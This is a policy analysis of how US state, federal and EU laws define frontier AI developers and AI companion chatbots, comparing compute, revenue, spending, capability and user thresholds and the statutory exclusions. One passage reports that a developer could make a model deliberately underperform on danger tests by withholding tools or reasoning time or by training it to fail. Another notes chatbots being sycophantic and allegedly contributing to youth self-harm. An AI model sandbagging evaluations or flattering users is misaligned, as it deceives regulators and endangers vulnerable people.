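It isn't obvious that the threshold should rise. Belfield wanted it to rise so that it would continue to affect only a few systems, and thought training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. But developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations,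 a developer could match it with 1.25 × 10^25.

A legislature that wants to keep covering the same level of capability should therefore lower the threshold over time, while one that wants to cover only the leading companies should raise it. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100 after two years.

### How well compute predicts danger

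Bommasani and colleagues list eight examples of frontier models from March 2025, but only Grok-3 is above 10^26 operations in Epoch's data. Three of the others appear to be below the European threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took 6.3 × 10^24 by the usual formula. Alibaba's QwQ-32B started from a model with 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24. Later training added to these totals, but probably not enough to bring any of the three near 10^26.

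Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a model can often solve harder problems if it writes out many intermediate steps before answering. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion active parameters uses 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^16 to write 100,000. The longer answer may be much better, but none of this compute counts as training. A company could therefore release a more capable product without training a new model.

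Distillation can produce a strong model with very little additional training. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on a set of difficult competition math problems, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. If the examples averaged 8,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each once, the fine-tuning took about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, less than one eighty-thousandth of the American threshold.

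Training compute also does not measure how a developer releases a model or how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues add that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute.

Defenders of compute accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should be an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine what safety measures a developer must take. Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though more reluctantly. More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of their report. Those who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about how useful the thresholds were, but all acknowledged significant flaws.

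Defenders of compute thresholds have good answers to some of the objections. Distillation needs a stronger parent model, so a law that covers the parent may still apply when a dangerous ability first appears. The compute used in reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason counts towards the threshold, even though the compute the model later uses to reason does not. If efficient developers reach a given capability a year or two after the developers with the largest training runs, regulators have that time to prepare.

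A second test can release a harmless model that a filter selected by mistake, but nobody re-examines a dangerous model that the filter missed. A filter should therefore have a low threshold and be followed by a more careful test. The American frontier laws instead have a high threshold and no later test of danger. California also tests revenue, but that measures a company's size and can't correct a mistake about its model. The EU comes closer to a real filter, because the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

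### Spending on research and development

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should focus on the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than on particular models or uses. They discuss a company's annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger for regulation.

A test based on the company rather than on a single model suits duties about how an organisation behaves. A company needs secure computers and a safe way for staff to report dangers whether its latest model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that outside auditors should examine a company's practices as a whole, because harm can arise from a model that the company never releases.

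Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 was the source of California's original $100 million revenue threshold. It also offered an alternative threshold of around $1 billion in annual research and capital spending, which would let a law cover a laboratory that spent enough but had no sales. California left out the spending test and later raised its revenue threshold to $500 million.

Spending on research also covers more than the cost of one training run. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, based on an assumed rental price for its chips, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. V3 would have counted as a tiny project under a law based only on the cost of the run, whereas including staff, failed experiments and chip purchases would have given a more accurate measure of the company's resources.

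Research spending is harder to calculate than revenue. A company may use the same data centre to train models at night and answer customers' questions during the day, so its accountants have to divide the cost between research and ordinary business. An investor might give a laboratory free computing time instead of cash, and the law would need a rule for valuing it. A spending test also covers companies that spend heavily on other kinds of AI, such as carmakers working on self-driving cars, unless the law adds a separate test for frontier models.

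Bommasani and colleagues warn against "customary developer-level metrics" that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. Defining large developers by their spending on AI avoids some of that criticism because it measures investment in the technology itself, but it still misses a company that builds a powerful model cheaply.

### Measured capability

A law could instead cover any developer whose model performs well enough. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the state of the art by a year or less. This definition adjusts automatically as models improve, and a developer can't avoid being covered just by using less compute.

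Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027 that matches the best model of March 2026. It is ten months behind, so it counts as frontier AI. If the company doesn't improve it, the model stops counting after March 2027, although it is as capable as it was in January. Excluding it then makes sense for an audit programme focused on the leading companies, but less sense for a law against catastrophic harm, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

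A law that covers developers based on their models' performance also has to specify how to measure performance, since one model may lead in programming and another in biology. It also has to specify whether unreleased models count towards the state of the art, because a developer may keep its best model for internal use. If they count, competitors cannot tell how far behind they are. If they don't, a company could have the most capable model in the world and not be covered until it releases that model.

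A law could test models for particular dangers against a fixed threshold, which avoids a comparison that changes over time. For example, it could cover any model that finds a certain share of the serious flaws in a set of test programs. If the law didn't require a model to be a foundation model, a test of how much a model helps with biological weapons could also cover the specialised protein models that fail the American generality test.

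A developer could deliberately fail such a test by running the model without useful tools, giving it little time to reason or training it to do badly on the questions. Bommasani and colleagues consider capability tests promising because the tests directly measure the risks such a law is meant to reduce, but they think it is not settled which tests to trust.

Auditors can't yet fully solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A capability test would therefore depend partly on the developer's honesty, as a compute test does.

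### Users and designation

A test based on the number of users targets harm from wide adoption. If a model with 100 million users gives bad medical advice, the total harm could be large even if the model is not very capable. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, because one person with a dangerous model may be enough to cause one. Developers of open-weight models also don't know how many people run their models after downloading them. Even for an ordinary chatbot, the law has to specify whether a person with two accounts counts twice, and whether people who use the model through another company's app count.

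Utah's House Bill 286 used the number of users only for a child protection duty, where audience size mattered. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill failed in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

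The European Commission can also designate individual models as having systemic risk. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the compute threshold misses.

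Designation by a regulator is the best way to deal with unusual cases such as DeepSeek's R1, which used little compute but attracted worldwide attention. But it is slow, and because the criteria have no fixed weights, a company can't be sure in advance how the regulator will apply them.

American experience with financial companies suggests that regulators' designations are also much easier to dispute than a company's revenue. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The council designated four, including the insurer MetLife. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and by the end of 2018 none of the four was still designated.

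### The federal FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines compute, revenue and spending. The bill's 22 July text divides frontier developers into three tiers. It counts the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and a company must exceed both thresholds to reach a higher tier.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
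|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a model | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties added at this tier | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Published risk framework; yearly independent audit; registration | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

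The audit of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own framework, and the assessment of a very large developer also checks whether the framework is good enough. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, must have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and it must report at least every six months. It must consider risks from models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases. The assessors have a lot of discretion because the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

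The lower revenue figure and monthly review would cover growing companies much sooner than the state laws do. The laboratory in the earlier example earned $10 million in January 2026, and its monthly revenue rose by $5 million each month after that. If it had no earlier revenue and had already spent $1 billion on AI, it would have counted as large on 1 May 2026, because its total revenue had reached $70 million by then. Under the state test, it does not become large until 1 January 2028.

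A laboratory with no revenue would still fall outside the higher tiers, however much it spent. Interest might count as revenue, though, because the bill doesn't define gross revenue. At 4% a year, $3 billion in the bank earns $10 million a month, so the laboratory would pass $50 million in the sixth month. Because a developer must exceed both the spending and revenue figures, a laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI in three years but earned only $3 billion would not be "very large", and no licensed organisation would have to assess its framework.

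The bill's definition of spending covers money for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. A company can't lower the figure by recording this money as a long-term investment instead of an immediate expense, because both count. The bill doesn't explain how to divide the cost of chips used both for training and for serving customers.

The US House of Representatives text seems to contain a mistake in its definition of an affiliate. California's law covers control "directly or through intermediaries", but the House text mentions only control through an intermediary. Under a literal reading, a parent that owns a laboratory directly is not its affiliate, so the parent's revenue and spending don't count. They would count if it owned the laboratory through a holding company. Congress can't have intended that, but a company near a threshold would have a reason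 to argue for the literal reading.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise any of these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. It would also require the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a dangerous model needed only 2 × 10^25 operations in 2028, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

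*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the bill's requirements as varying with the size of the developer. This is more accurate than the description in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), which says the obligations depend on what a system can do, because the bill's thresholds don't measure what a system can do.

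Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The thresholds may therefore change.

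Keith reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The bill expires if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, and Keith expects Frank Pallone to take over the Energy and Commerce Committee (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). The bill has some chance of returning because Trahan helped write it.

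### Five companies under five tests

The differences between the tests are easiest to see with invented companies:

- A technology group trains a leading model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It has $100 billion in annual revenue, has spent $30 billion on AI in three years and has 500 million monthly users.
- A private laboratory trains an equally good model with 3 × 10^26 operations but uses it only internally. It has spent $3 billion and has no revenue.
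- An open-weight laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations that is six months behind the best. It earns $80 million a year and has spent $400 million. Its own app has 20 million users, and an unknown number of people have downloaded the model.
- A retail group trains a weak shopping assistant with 10^23 operations. It earns $50 billion a year, has spent $1.2 billion on AI, mostly for warehouse robots, and its assistant has 60 million users.
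- A chat company fine-tunes another developer's leading model with 10^22 operations. It earns $700 million a year, has spent $200 million on AI and has 80 million users.

| Company | Compute over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million last year | AI spending of $1 billion in three years | Model within a year of the best | At least 45 million monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
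| Private laboratory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if unreleased models count | No |
| Open-weight laboratory | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Retail group | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chat company | No, if only its own compute counts | Yes | No | Depends on whether a licensed model counts | Yes |

Capability is the only single test that separates the three companies that build strong models from the two that don't, but it is also the hardest to measure reliably. A test based on revenue alone covers the retailer and misses both laboratories.

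California's combination of compute and revenue tests covers only the technology group. The compute test excludes the retailer and the chat company, which is an improvement, but the revenue test excludes the private laboratory. Replacing revenue with spending would cover the laboratory and still exclude the retailer. A rule that required a frontier model and either high revenue or high spending would do the same, and would also cover a company that earned a lot but trained its models cheaply.

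The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier requires all three tests to be met, so it covers only the technology group unless the private laboratory's interest counts as revenue. Each added requirement protects more companies from duties that don't suit them, but also gives a dangerous developer another way to avoid coverage. Making the tests alternatives has the opposite effect, so a law that applied to any company meeting at least one of the five would cover the retailer because of its shops.

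The open-weight laboratory is the hardest to include. A capability test would cover it, but adding the usual revenue or spending requirement would exclude it. A legislature that wants to cover it has to either impose some expensive duties on a medium-sized company or write lighter duties for companies of that size.

Combining tests also affects when a company learns whether the law covers it. If a law requires both high compute and a dangerous capability, the developer can't be sure it is covered until training is over. If either is enough, a developer planning a very large run knows from the start, but a developer of a small model may find out only when someone tests the model. Duties to store the weights securely and protect safety staff would then have to start when the compute test is met, while a duty to limit access to a dangerous model could wait for the capability result.

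## What makes a chatbot an artificial intelligence companion

Definitions of an AI companion describe how a product converses. Most contain no numbers, unlike the frontier definitions, which depend on computing operations and dollar amounts that a company can at least estimate. The companion definitions differ mainly in whether they depend on what the chatbot can do, how it behaves, or what its maker designed or marketed it for.

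### Capability, behaviour and intent

Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, sort the companion definitions in state and federal bills into three models. They rank the models from broad to narrow:

- The capability model, taken from California's Senate Bill 243, covers a chatbot that can simulate social interaction, however its maker markets it.
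- The behaviour model, taken from New York's 2025 law, depends on what the chatbot does in conversation, such as asking about the user's feelings unprompted.
- The intent model, taken from the federal GUARD Act, depends on whether the developer designed or marketed the chatbot to simulate a personal or emotional relationship.

Suppose a company sells a meal-planning chatbot that can also talk sympathetically about a user's divorce and recall the conversation a week later. A capability test probably covers it. A behaviour test covers it only if it does certain things, such as bringing up the divorce unprompted. An intent test doesn't cover it, because the company designed and sold it to plan meals.

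The ranking doesn't hold for every product. An app sold as a "best friend" that never asks an unprompted question about feelings would meet an intent test but not New York's behaviour test. New York's definition also tests intent, because it begins with the words "designed to simulate". That could make it narrower than the GUARD Act's, which Gluck and Fryc rank below it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, about half of them specifically on companions. It warned that definitions based on conversational capability may cover general-purpose assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps whose main purpose is not companionship.

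### The texts side by side

The table gives each definition without its exclusions. California's wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). New York has two definitions, one in Article 47 of its General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), and one in the new Article 48, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's wording comes from Senate Bill 3262 as introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act*. The entries for Washington and the GUARD Act follow Gluck and Fryc's descriptions of the bills as they stood in February 2026.

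| Law or bill | What makes a chatbot a companion | Main test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Natural language interface; adaptive, human-like responses; capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship across interactions | Capability | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, Article 47 | Designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Behaviour and intent | In force since 5 November 2025 |
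| New York, Article 48 | Generative AI; natural language interface; ongoing, adaptive responses | Capability | Signed 28 October 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Natural language interface; adaptive, human-like responses; able to sustain a relationship across interactions | Capability | Companion rules in force 1 January 2027 |
| Washington, House Bill 2225 | Remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a personal dialogue | Behaviour | Bill, as of February 2026 |
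| United States, GUARD Act | Designed or marketed to simulate a personal or emotional relationship | Intent | Introduced October 2025 |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 3262 | Capable of adaptive, personalised and emotionally resonant responses that sustain a long-term relationship; presumed if it remembers past conversations | Capability, with a presumption | Bill, as introduced |

Gluck and Fryc list another Washington bill, Senate Bill 5870, under the capability model, so the state's legislators had more than one model to choose from. The Future of Privacy Forum expected Washington to enact chatbot legislation imminently. The February wording is not a reliable guide to the final law, because a definition can change a lot before the governor signs a bill, as Connecticut's did.

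The GUARD Act combines its intent test with a general definition of a chatbot as a system that accepts open-ended input and produces content its developer did not write in advance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), the bill would ban AI companions for minors. A narrow definition suits such a severe rule because a capability test might also stop teenagers from using general assistants.

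California has instead kept its broad definition and attached heavier duties to it. Senate Bill 1119, approved on 10 September 2026, defines "companion chatbot" as Senate Bill 243 does, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which gives the text. From 1 July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion. Those that admit children must also limit sessions to an hour by default, among other safeguards, and the law provides for independent child safety audits. A company that wrongly decided its product wasn't a companion risked missing a suicide protocol and some notices under the 2025 law, but the same mistake will now mean missing a whole safety programme.

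### What each element requires

California and Connecticut treat a chatbot as a companion only if it has a natural language interface, meaning that users can type or speak to it in ordinary sentences. A robotic pet that only recognises its owner and purrs doesn't qualify, even if the owner becomes attached to it. New York's Article 47 doesn't mention such an interface, but it covers products that ask questions and keep up a dialogue, which they could hardly do without one.

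The responses must also be adaptive and human-like. A telephone line that plays the same recording to every caller is not adaptive. A spelling checker adapts to each sentence, but its corrections don't resemble a person talking. Nearly every chatbot built on a large language model meets both conditions, so this requirement mostly excludes older, scripted software.

Anthropomorphic features make software seem human, such as a name, a face, a voice or a remark like "I missed you". In Connecticut's definition they are only one example of how responses can be human-like, so a chatbot without a name or face can still qualify. California's definition requires that a chatbot be capable of meeting social needs, "including by" exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship. The wording leaves it unclear whether these are two requirements or two examples.

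A chatbot that comforts a lonely person for an evening and then forgets the conversation is not a companion under California's law if the definition requires the ability to sustain a relationship, but it may be one if that ability is only an example. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the features in California's definition as separate elements, which suggests that a chatbot needs them all. Connecticut avoided the problem by making the ability to sustain a relationship a separate, numbered requirement.

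California and Connecticut define neither "relationship" nor "interaction". New York's Article 47 gives non-exhaustive examples of human relationships, including intimate, romantic or platonic interactions and companionship. If each message and reply counted as an interaction, any chatbot that could follow a conversation would have several interactions with a user within minutes. Connecticut's notice rule points to a longer unit, because it requires reminders during a "continuous" interaction, and for adults these are hours apart. An interaction that can last for hours has to be a whole session. To qualify as a companion, a chatbot therefore has to carry something over from one session to the next, which in practice usually means memory.

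A chatbot with a fixed personality but no memory of the user probably falls outside the definition, which requires that the chatbot itself be able to sustain the relationship. For example, a user may feel a continuing relationship with a sea captain character who always has the same voice and life story, even if the captain never remembers the user.

A product probably still meets a capability test when memory is switched off for one user, because it can remember its other users. Senate Bill 1119 supports this reading. It requires operators to disable "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones, by default for children. If a chatbot stopped being a companion when its memory was off, an operator that obeyed this rule would avoid the rest of the law.

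The last element, meeting a user's social needs, is in California's definition but not in Connecticut's. These needs plausibly include company, affection and the sense that someone is listening. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), lists friendship, romantic or erotic relationships, mentoring and therapy as needs that apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi offer to serve. Including mentoring makes the category quite wide, because a career coach or a maths tutor could provide it.

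New York's Article 47 is more specific about behaviour. If a user asks for a bus time and the chatbot adds, "You sounded lonely last night. Are you feeling better?", it has asked an unprompted emotional question. A chatbot that asks what happened after the user says the day has been awful is probably responding directly. The law joins its three behaviours with "and", so a chatbot must show all of them to meet the definition. One that remembers its users and discusses their marriages for months is outside it if it never asks an unprompted emotional question. Bills in Virginia and Tennessee copied this model but, according to Gluck and Fryc, did not require the unprompted questions to be about emotions.

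### How Connecticut's wording changed

Connecticut's raised bill, with its three listed behaviours, resembled New York's Article 47. The committee's substitute, File No. 338, was much broader and would have covered any AI model that communicates with people in natural language and "simulates human conversation and interaction through text, audio or video". Although the substitute used the label "companion", its wording would fit among the definitions of chatbots in general in Gluck and Fryc's chart.

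For example, a museum offers a chatbot guide that answers visitors' questions about the paintings and forgets each visitor afterwards. The guide met the committee's main test because it converses in natural language, although the museum might have been able to use an exclusion. The Connecticut General Assembly's final act requires the ability to sustain a relationship across interactions, which the guide lacks, so the museum no longer needs an exclusion. For the same reason, companies no longer need one for a language-practice partner that starts afresh each time or a search engine that answers conversationally but keeps no history.

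The added requirement of "adaptive, human-like responses" makes less difference. Software that simulates human conversation usually gives human-like responses, and a modern chatbot adapts them to what the user writes. The requirement mainly helps companies whose chatbots choose from a fixed set of replies.

The act also replaced the committee's term "model", defined as a component of an information system, with "any form of artificial intelligence" that has a natural language interface. Read literally, the committee's text could have made a bare language model a companion before anyone built a product around it. The act's wording fits the finished product better, because a language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations and generally needs surrounding software to sustain a relationship.

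However, the act is broader than the raised bill in one respect, because it requires only that a chatbot be able to sustain a relationship, not that it be designed to simulate one. A developer can therefore no longer argue that its product falls outside the definition because it was never intended to be a companion.

Connecticut borrowed much of California's wording but left out "social needs", so its definition could cover task-based products that remember their users. For instance, a running-coach chatbot that greets a user by name, recalls last month's knee injury and adjusts the training plan arguably sustains a coaching relationship. In California, its operator could argue that running advice does not meet a social need. In Connecticut, the operator would have to argue that "relationship" means a personal one, or rely on an exclusion.

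That argument has some support, because the statute defines a "companion", and few people would use that word for a training plan. But one of the Connecticut statute's exclusions, for certain healthcare tools, applies only if the tool "is not designed to meet a user's social or emotional needs". A court could infer that the legislature would have put social needs in the main definition if it had wanted to require them.

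The omission probably changes the result for few conversational products, because almost any chatbot that can talk like a person and remember its user across sessions can also provide some company. It mostly affects tools that keep strictly to one task, and several of those have their own exclusions.

### Why a general assistant can qualify

Suppose a company sells an assistant for drafting emails, writing code and answering questions. Its memory feature stores notes on past conversations. On Monday, a user mentions that she is nervous about a job interview on Thursday. On Friday, she asks for a soup recipe in a new conversation. The software adds Monday's note to the model's input, and the assistant gives her the recipe and asks whether she still feels nervous about the job.

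The assistant has a natural language interface, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and has continued a personal exchange from one session to another. These features meet Connecticut's main test, unless a court reads "relationship" narrowly. They probably meet California's too, because the question about the interview could comfort someone who has nobody else to ask it. The company's advertising does not affect either result, although it can matter for some exclusions.

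New York's Article 47 is harder to apply. The assistant remembered the user and asked about her feelings unprompted, and it may keep up a personal dialogue if she answers. But the company can argue that it designed the product for work, not to simulate a relationship. *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, from the New York Governor's Office, supports this argument a little because it describes companions as systems that simulate human relationships, for example by posing as a friend or romantic partner. The assistant would probably fall outside the GUARD Act's test for the same reason.

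Two California Assembly committees described companion chatbots differently within about two weeks. In June 2026, the Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described them as systems "marketed specifically" to give emotional support, simulate friendship or romance and fulfil social needs. On 1 July, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". It noted that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic, meaning they flatter and agree with the user too readily.

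The privacy committee's reading fits the statute better, because the main definition doesn't mention marketing. But the committee also described companion chatbots as "designed for sustained social interactions", which is not entirely consistent with that reading. Both analyses were written after the definition, which dates from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the legislature meant then. They are more relevant to Senate Bill 1119, which adopted the definition again.

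That law's exemptions are better evidence. They cover universities that provide a companion chatbot exclusively for educational settings, and organisations that provide one exclusively to their staff for work. Few universities or employers provide chatbots designed to act as friends, but many provide general assistants. The exemptions make most sense if the legislature thought some of those assistants were companions.

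Another argument for including them is that a law limited to products sold as companions could miss most of the cases that worried the privacy committee. The committee listed eight cases from 2023 to 2026 in which someone alleged that a chatbot had contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence involving a teenager or young adult. Six involved ChatGPT and two involved Character.AI, which sells custom personalities. The list doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous, because it has far more users and the claims are allegations. One of the six ChatGPT cases concerns Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in April 2025. Senate Bill 1119's official short title, "Adam's Law", appears to refer to him.

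An intent test might still cover some general assistants. The same committee noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said ChatGPT could "act like a friend". If a court treated such remarks as marketing, the GUARD Act could cover ChatGPT. But coverage would then depend on what executives say, and a competitor with an identical product would be exempt if its executives made no such remarks.

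### A presumption from memory and a near-universal definition

Illinois's Senate Bill 3262 deals with general assistants more directly. Its definition applies "irrespective of how the system is marketed or labeled", and the bill presumes that an application is a companion if it retains memory of past conversations with a specific user to inform future responses. Once the state proved that the assistant in the example had this memory, the company would have to show why the assistant was not a companion. It could argue, for instance, that the assistant can't give emotionally resonant responses or sustain a one-on-one relationship. The bill doesn't specify how much evidence the company would need.

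The presumption is easy to apply, because engineers know whether their software stores conversations, but it is also very broad. A programming assistant that recalls an earlier discussion of a user's code would be presumed a companion, although a shop that remembers only a customer's purchases would not. Removing the memory would remove the presumption. The product could in theory still meet the main definition, but without a record of earlier conversations it would have difficulty sustaining a "long-term" relationship with a user.

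New York's Article 48 goes further by defining a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to its user. The definition includes Article 47's companions but doesn't require a relationship, memory or human-like responses. A homework helper that stores no memory of each pupil therefore qualifies, unless one of the law's narrow exceptions applies. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that when Governor Hochul signed the law, she said minors would lose access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends. The definition covers far more products than that, and the same report gives ChatGPT as an example.

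Article 48 prohibits several of the features usually used to define a companion, instead of using them in its definition. Unless the operator has used a permitted method to determine that a user is not a minor, it may not let the chatbot imply a personal relationship, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or use personal information from a previous session. The assistant that asked about the job interview would break the last two rules. A homework helper that does none of the prohibited things can stay as it is, even though the law calls it a companion.

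Before the governor signed the bill, the Business Council of New York State called this definition overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The criticism is fair, but a business's burden also depends on how many of the prohibited features its chatbot has. Those features are not always easy to identify. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that several categories in the law were broadly worded or undefined.

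The bill borrows Article 47's definition of an AI companion and expressly leaves that article in force, so CCIA (2026) was wrong to argue, in its request for a veto, that the bill "completely ignores" Article 47. CCIA had a stronger case when it complained of a separate layer of regulation. From January 2027, New York will have a narrow class of companions that must have suicide protocols and give reminders to users of every age, and a much larger class that must keep certain features from minors. A general assistant can easily fall into the larger class but not the narrow one.

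## Which chatbots are excluded, and how borderline products come out

A chatbot that meets Connecticut's main test can still fall outside the companion rules, because the act lists seven exclusions. Most of these exclusions have strict conditions, so adding one feature can bring a product back under the law.

### The seven exclusions

The table condenses the Connecticut General Assembly's final text.

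| Exclusion | Conditions | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Business and service chatbots | Used only for listed purposes, including business operations, customer service, technical assistance, patient care in a facility, education and financial services; not marketed to consumers as a companion | "only"; "not marketed" |
| Game characters | Replies limited to the game; unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a dialogue on other unrelated topics | "limited to"; "cannot" |
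| Voice devices | Stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant; does not sustain a relationship or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional attachment | "stand-alone"; "does not sustain" |
| Curriculum tools | Narrowly tailored; used in school or instructional settings; designed solely for specific learning objectives; no open-ended companionship | "narrowly tailored"; "solely" |
| Health support | Used solely for purposes such as health education, clinical support or medication reminders; does not pose as human or use anthropomorphic features; not designed to meet social or emotional needs | "solely"; "does not use" |
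| Narrow task tools | Outputs on a discrete topic or function; primary function is not to discuss mental health | "narrow"; "primary function" |
| Upstream suppliers | Supplies a model or system to someone else and does not solely determine its use case, interface or deployment context | "to the extent"; "solely" |

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research reads "only" in the business exclusion as "exclusively", but the act doesn't specify whether the business's use or the customer's use matters. If a passenger tells an airline's chatbot about her divorce, she is using it for something other than customer service, even though the airline still uses it only for that purpose. The exclusion makes more sense if it depends on how the business uses the chatbot, because a company can't control what its customers type.

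It is also unclear whether the list of business purposes covers education only when it is part of a business's own operations. The list starts with "a business's operational purposes" and ends with "education or financial services". If education counts on its own, a tutoring chatbot that a company sells to parents could qualify. Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises the exclusion as covering "purely operational business chatbots", which suggests a narrower reading. The narrower reading also explains why the legislature wrote a separate exclusion for curriculum tools. That exclusion's strict conditions would rarely matter if any educational chatbot could rely on the business exclusion.

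The exclusion for voice devices adds little to the main test, because a speaker that can't sustain a relationship wouldn't count as a companion anyway. The exclusion matters only for a speaker that could sustain a relationship but doesn't, perhaps because its memory feature is off.

The exclusion for narrow task tools is the most useful to companies, and it overlaps with the one for health support. Suppose a pill-reminder app calls itself Molly and tells users it is proud of them. It doesn't qualify for the health exclusion because it uses anthropomorphic features. But it probably still qualifies as a narrow task tool, because reminding people to take pills is a discrete function and has little to do with mental health. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that other states have similar exclusions, but that Connecticut's appears narrower because of its limit on mental health.

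### How one feature defeats an exclusion

An airline's support bot can remember a customer's bookings and lost suitcase and still qualify for the business exclusion, because this is part of customer service. It can probably also ask whether she enjoyed her holiday, as a polite human agent might. But if the airline lets the bot chat with her between flights about her family and her fear of flying, and has it message her when she hasn't written for a week, the bot is probably a companion. The airline is no longer using it only for customer service, and the conversations no longer keep to a discrete topic. As a companion, the bot would need a suicide-prevention protocol.

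An airline that advertises its bot as "your travel companion" risks failing the marketing condition, although a court might read "companion" as a guide rather than a friend. A bot that handles only bookings could still rely on the exclusion for narrow task tools, which has no marketing condition.

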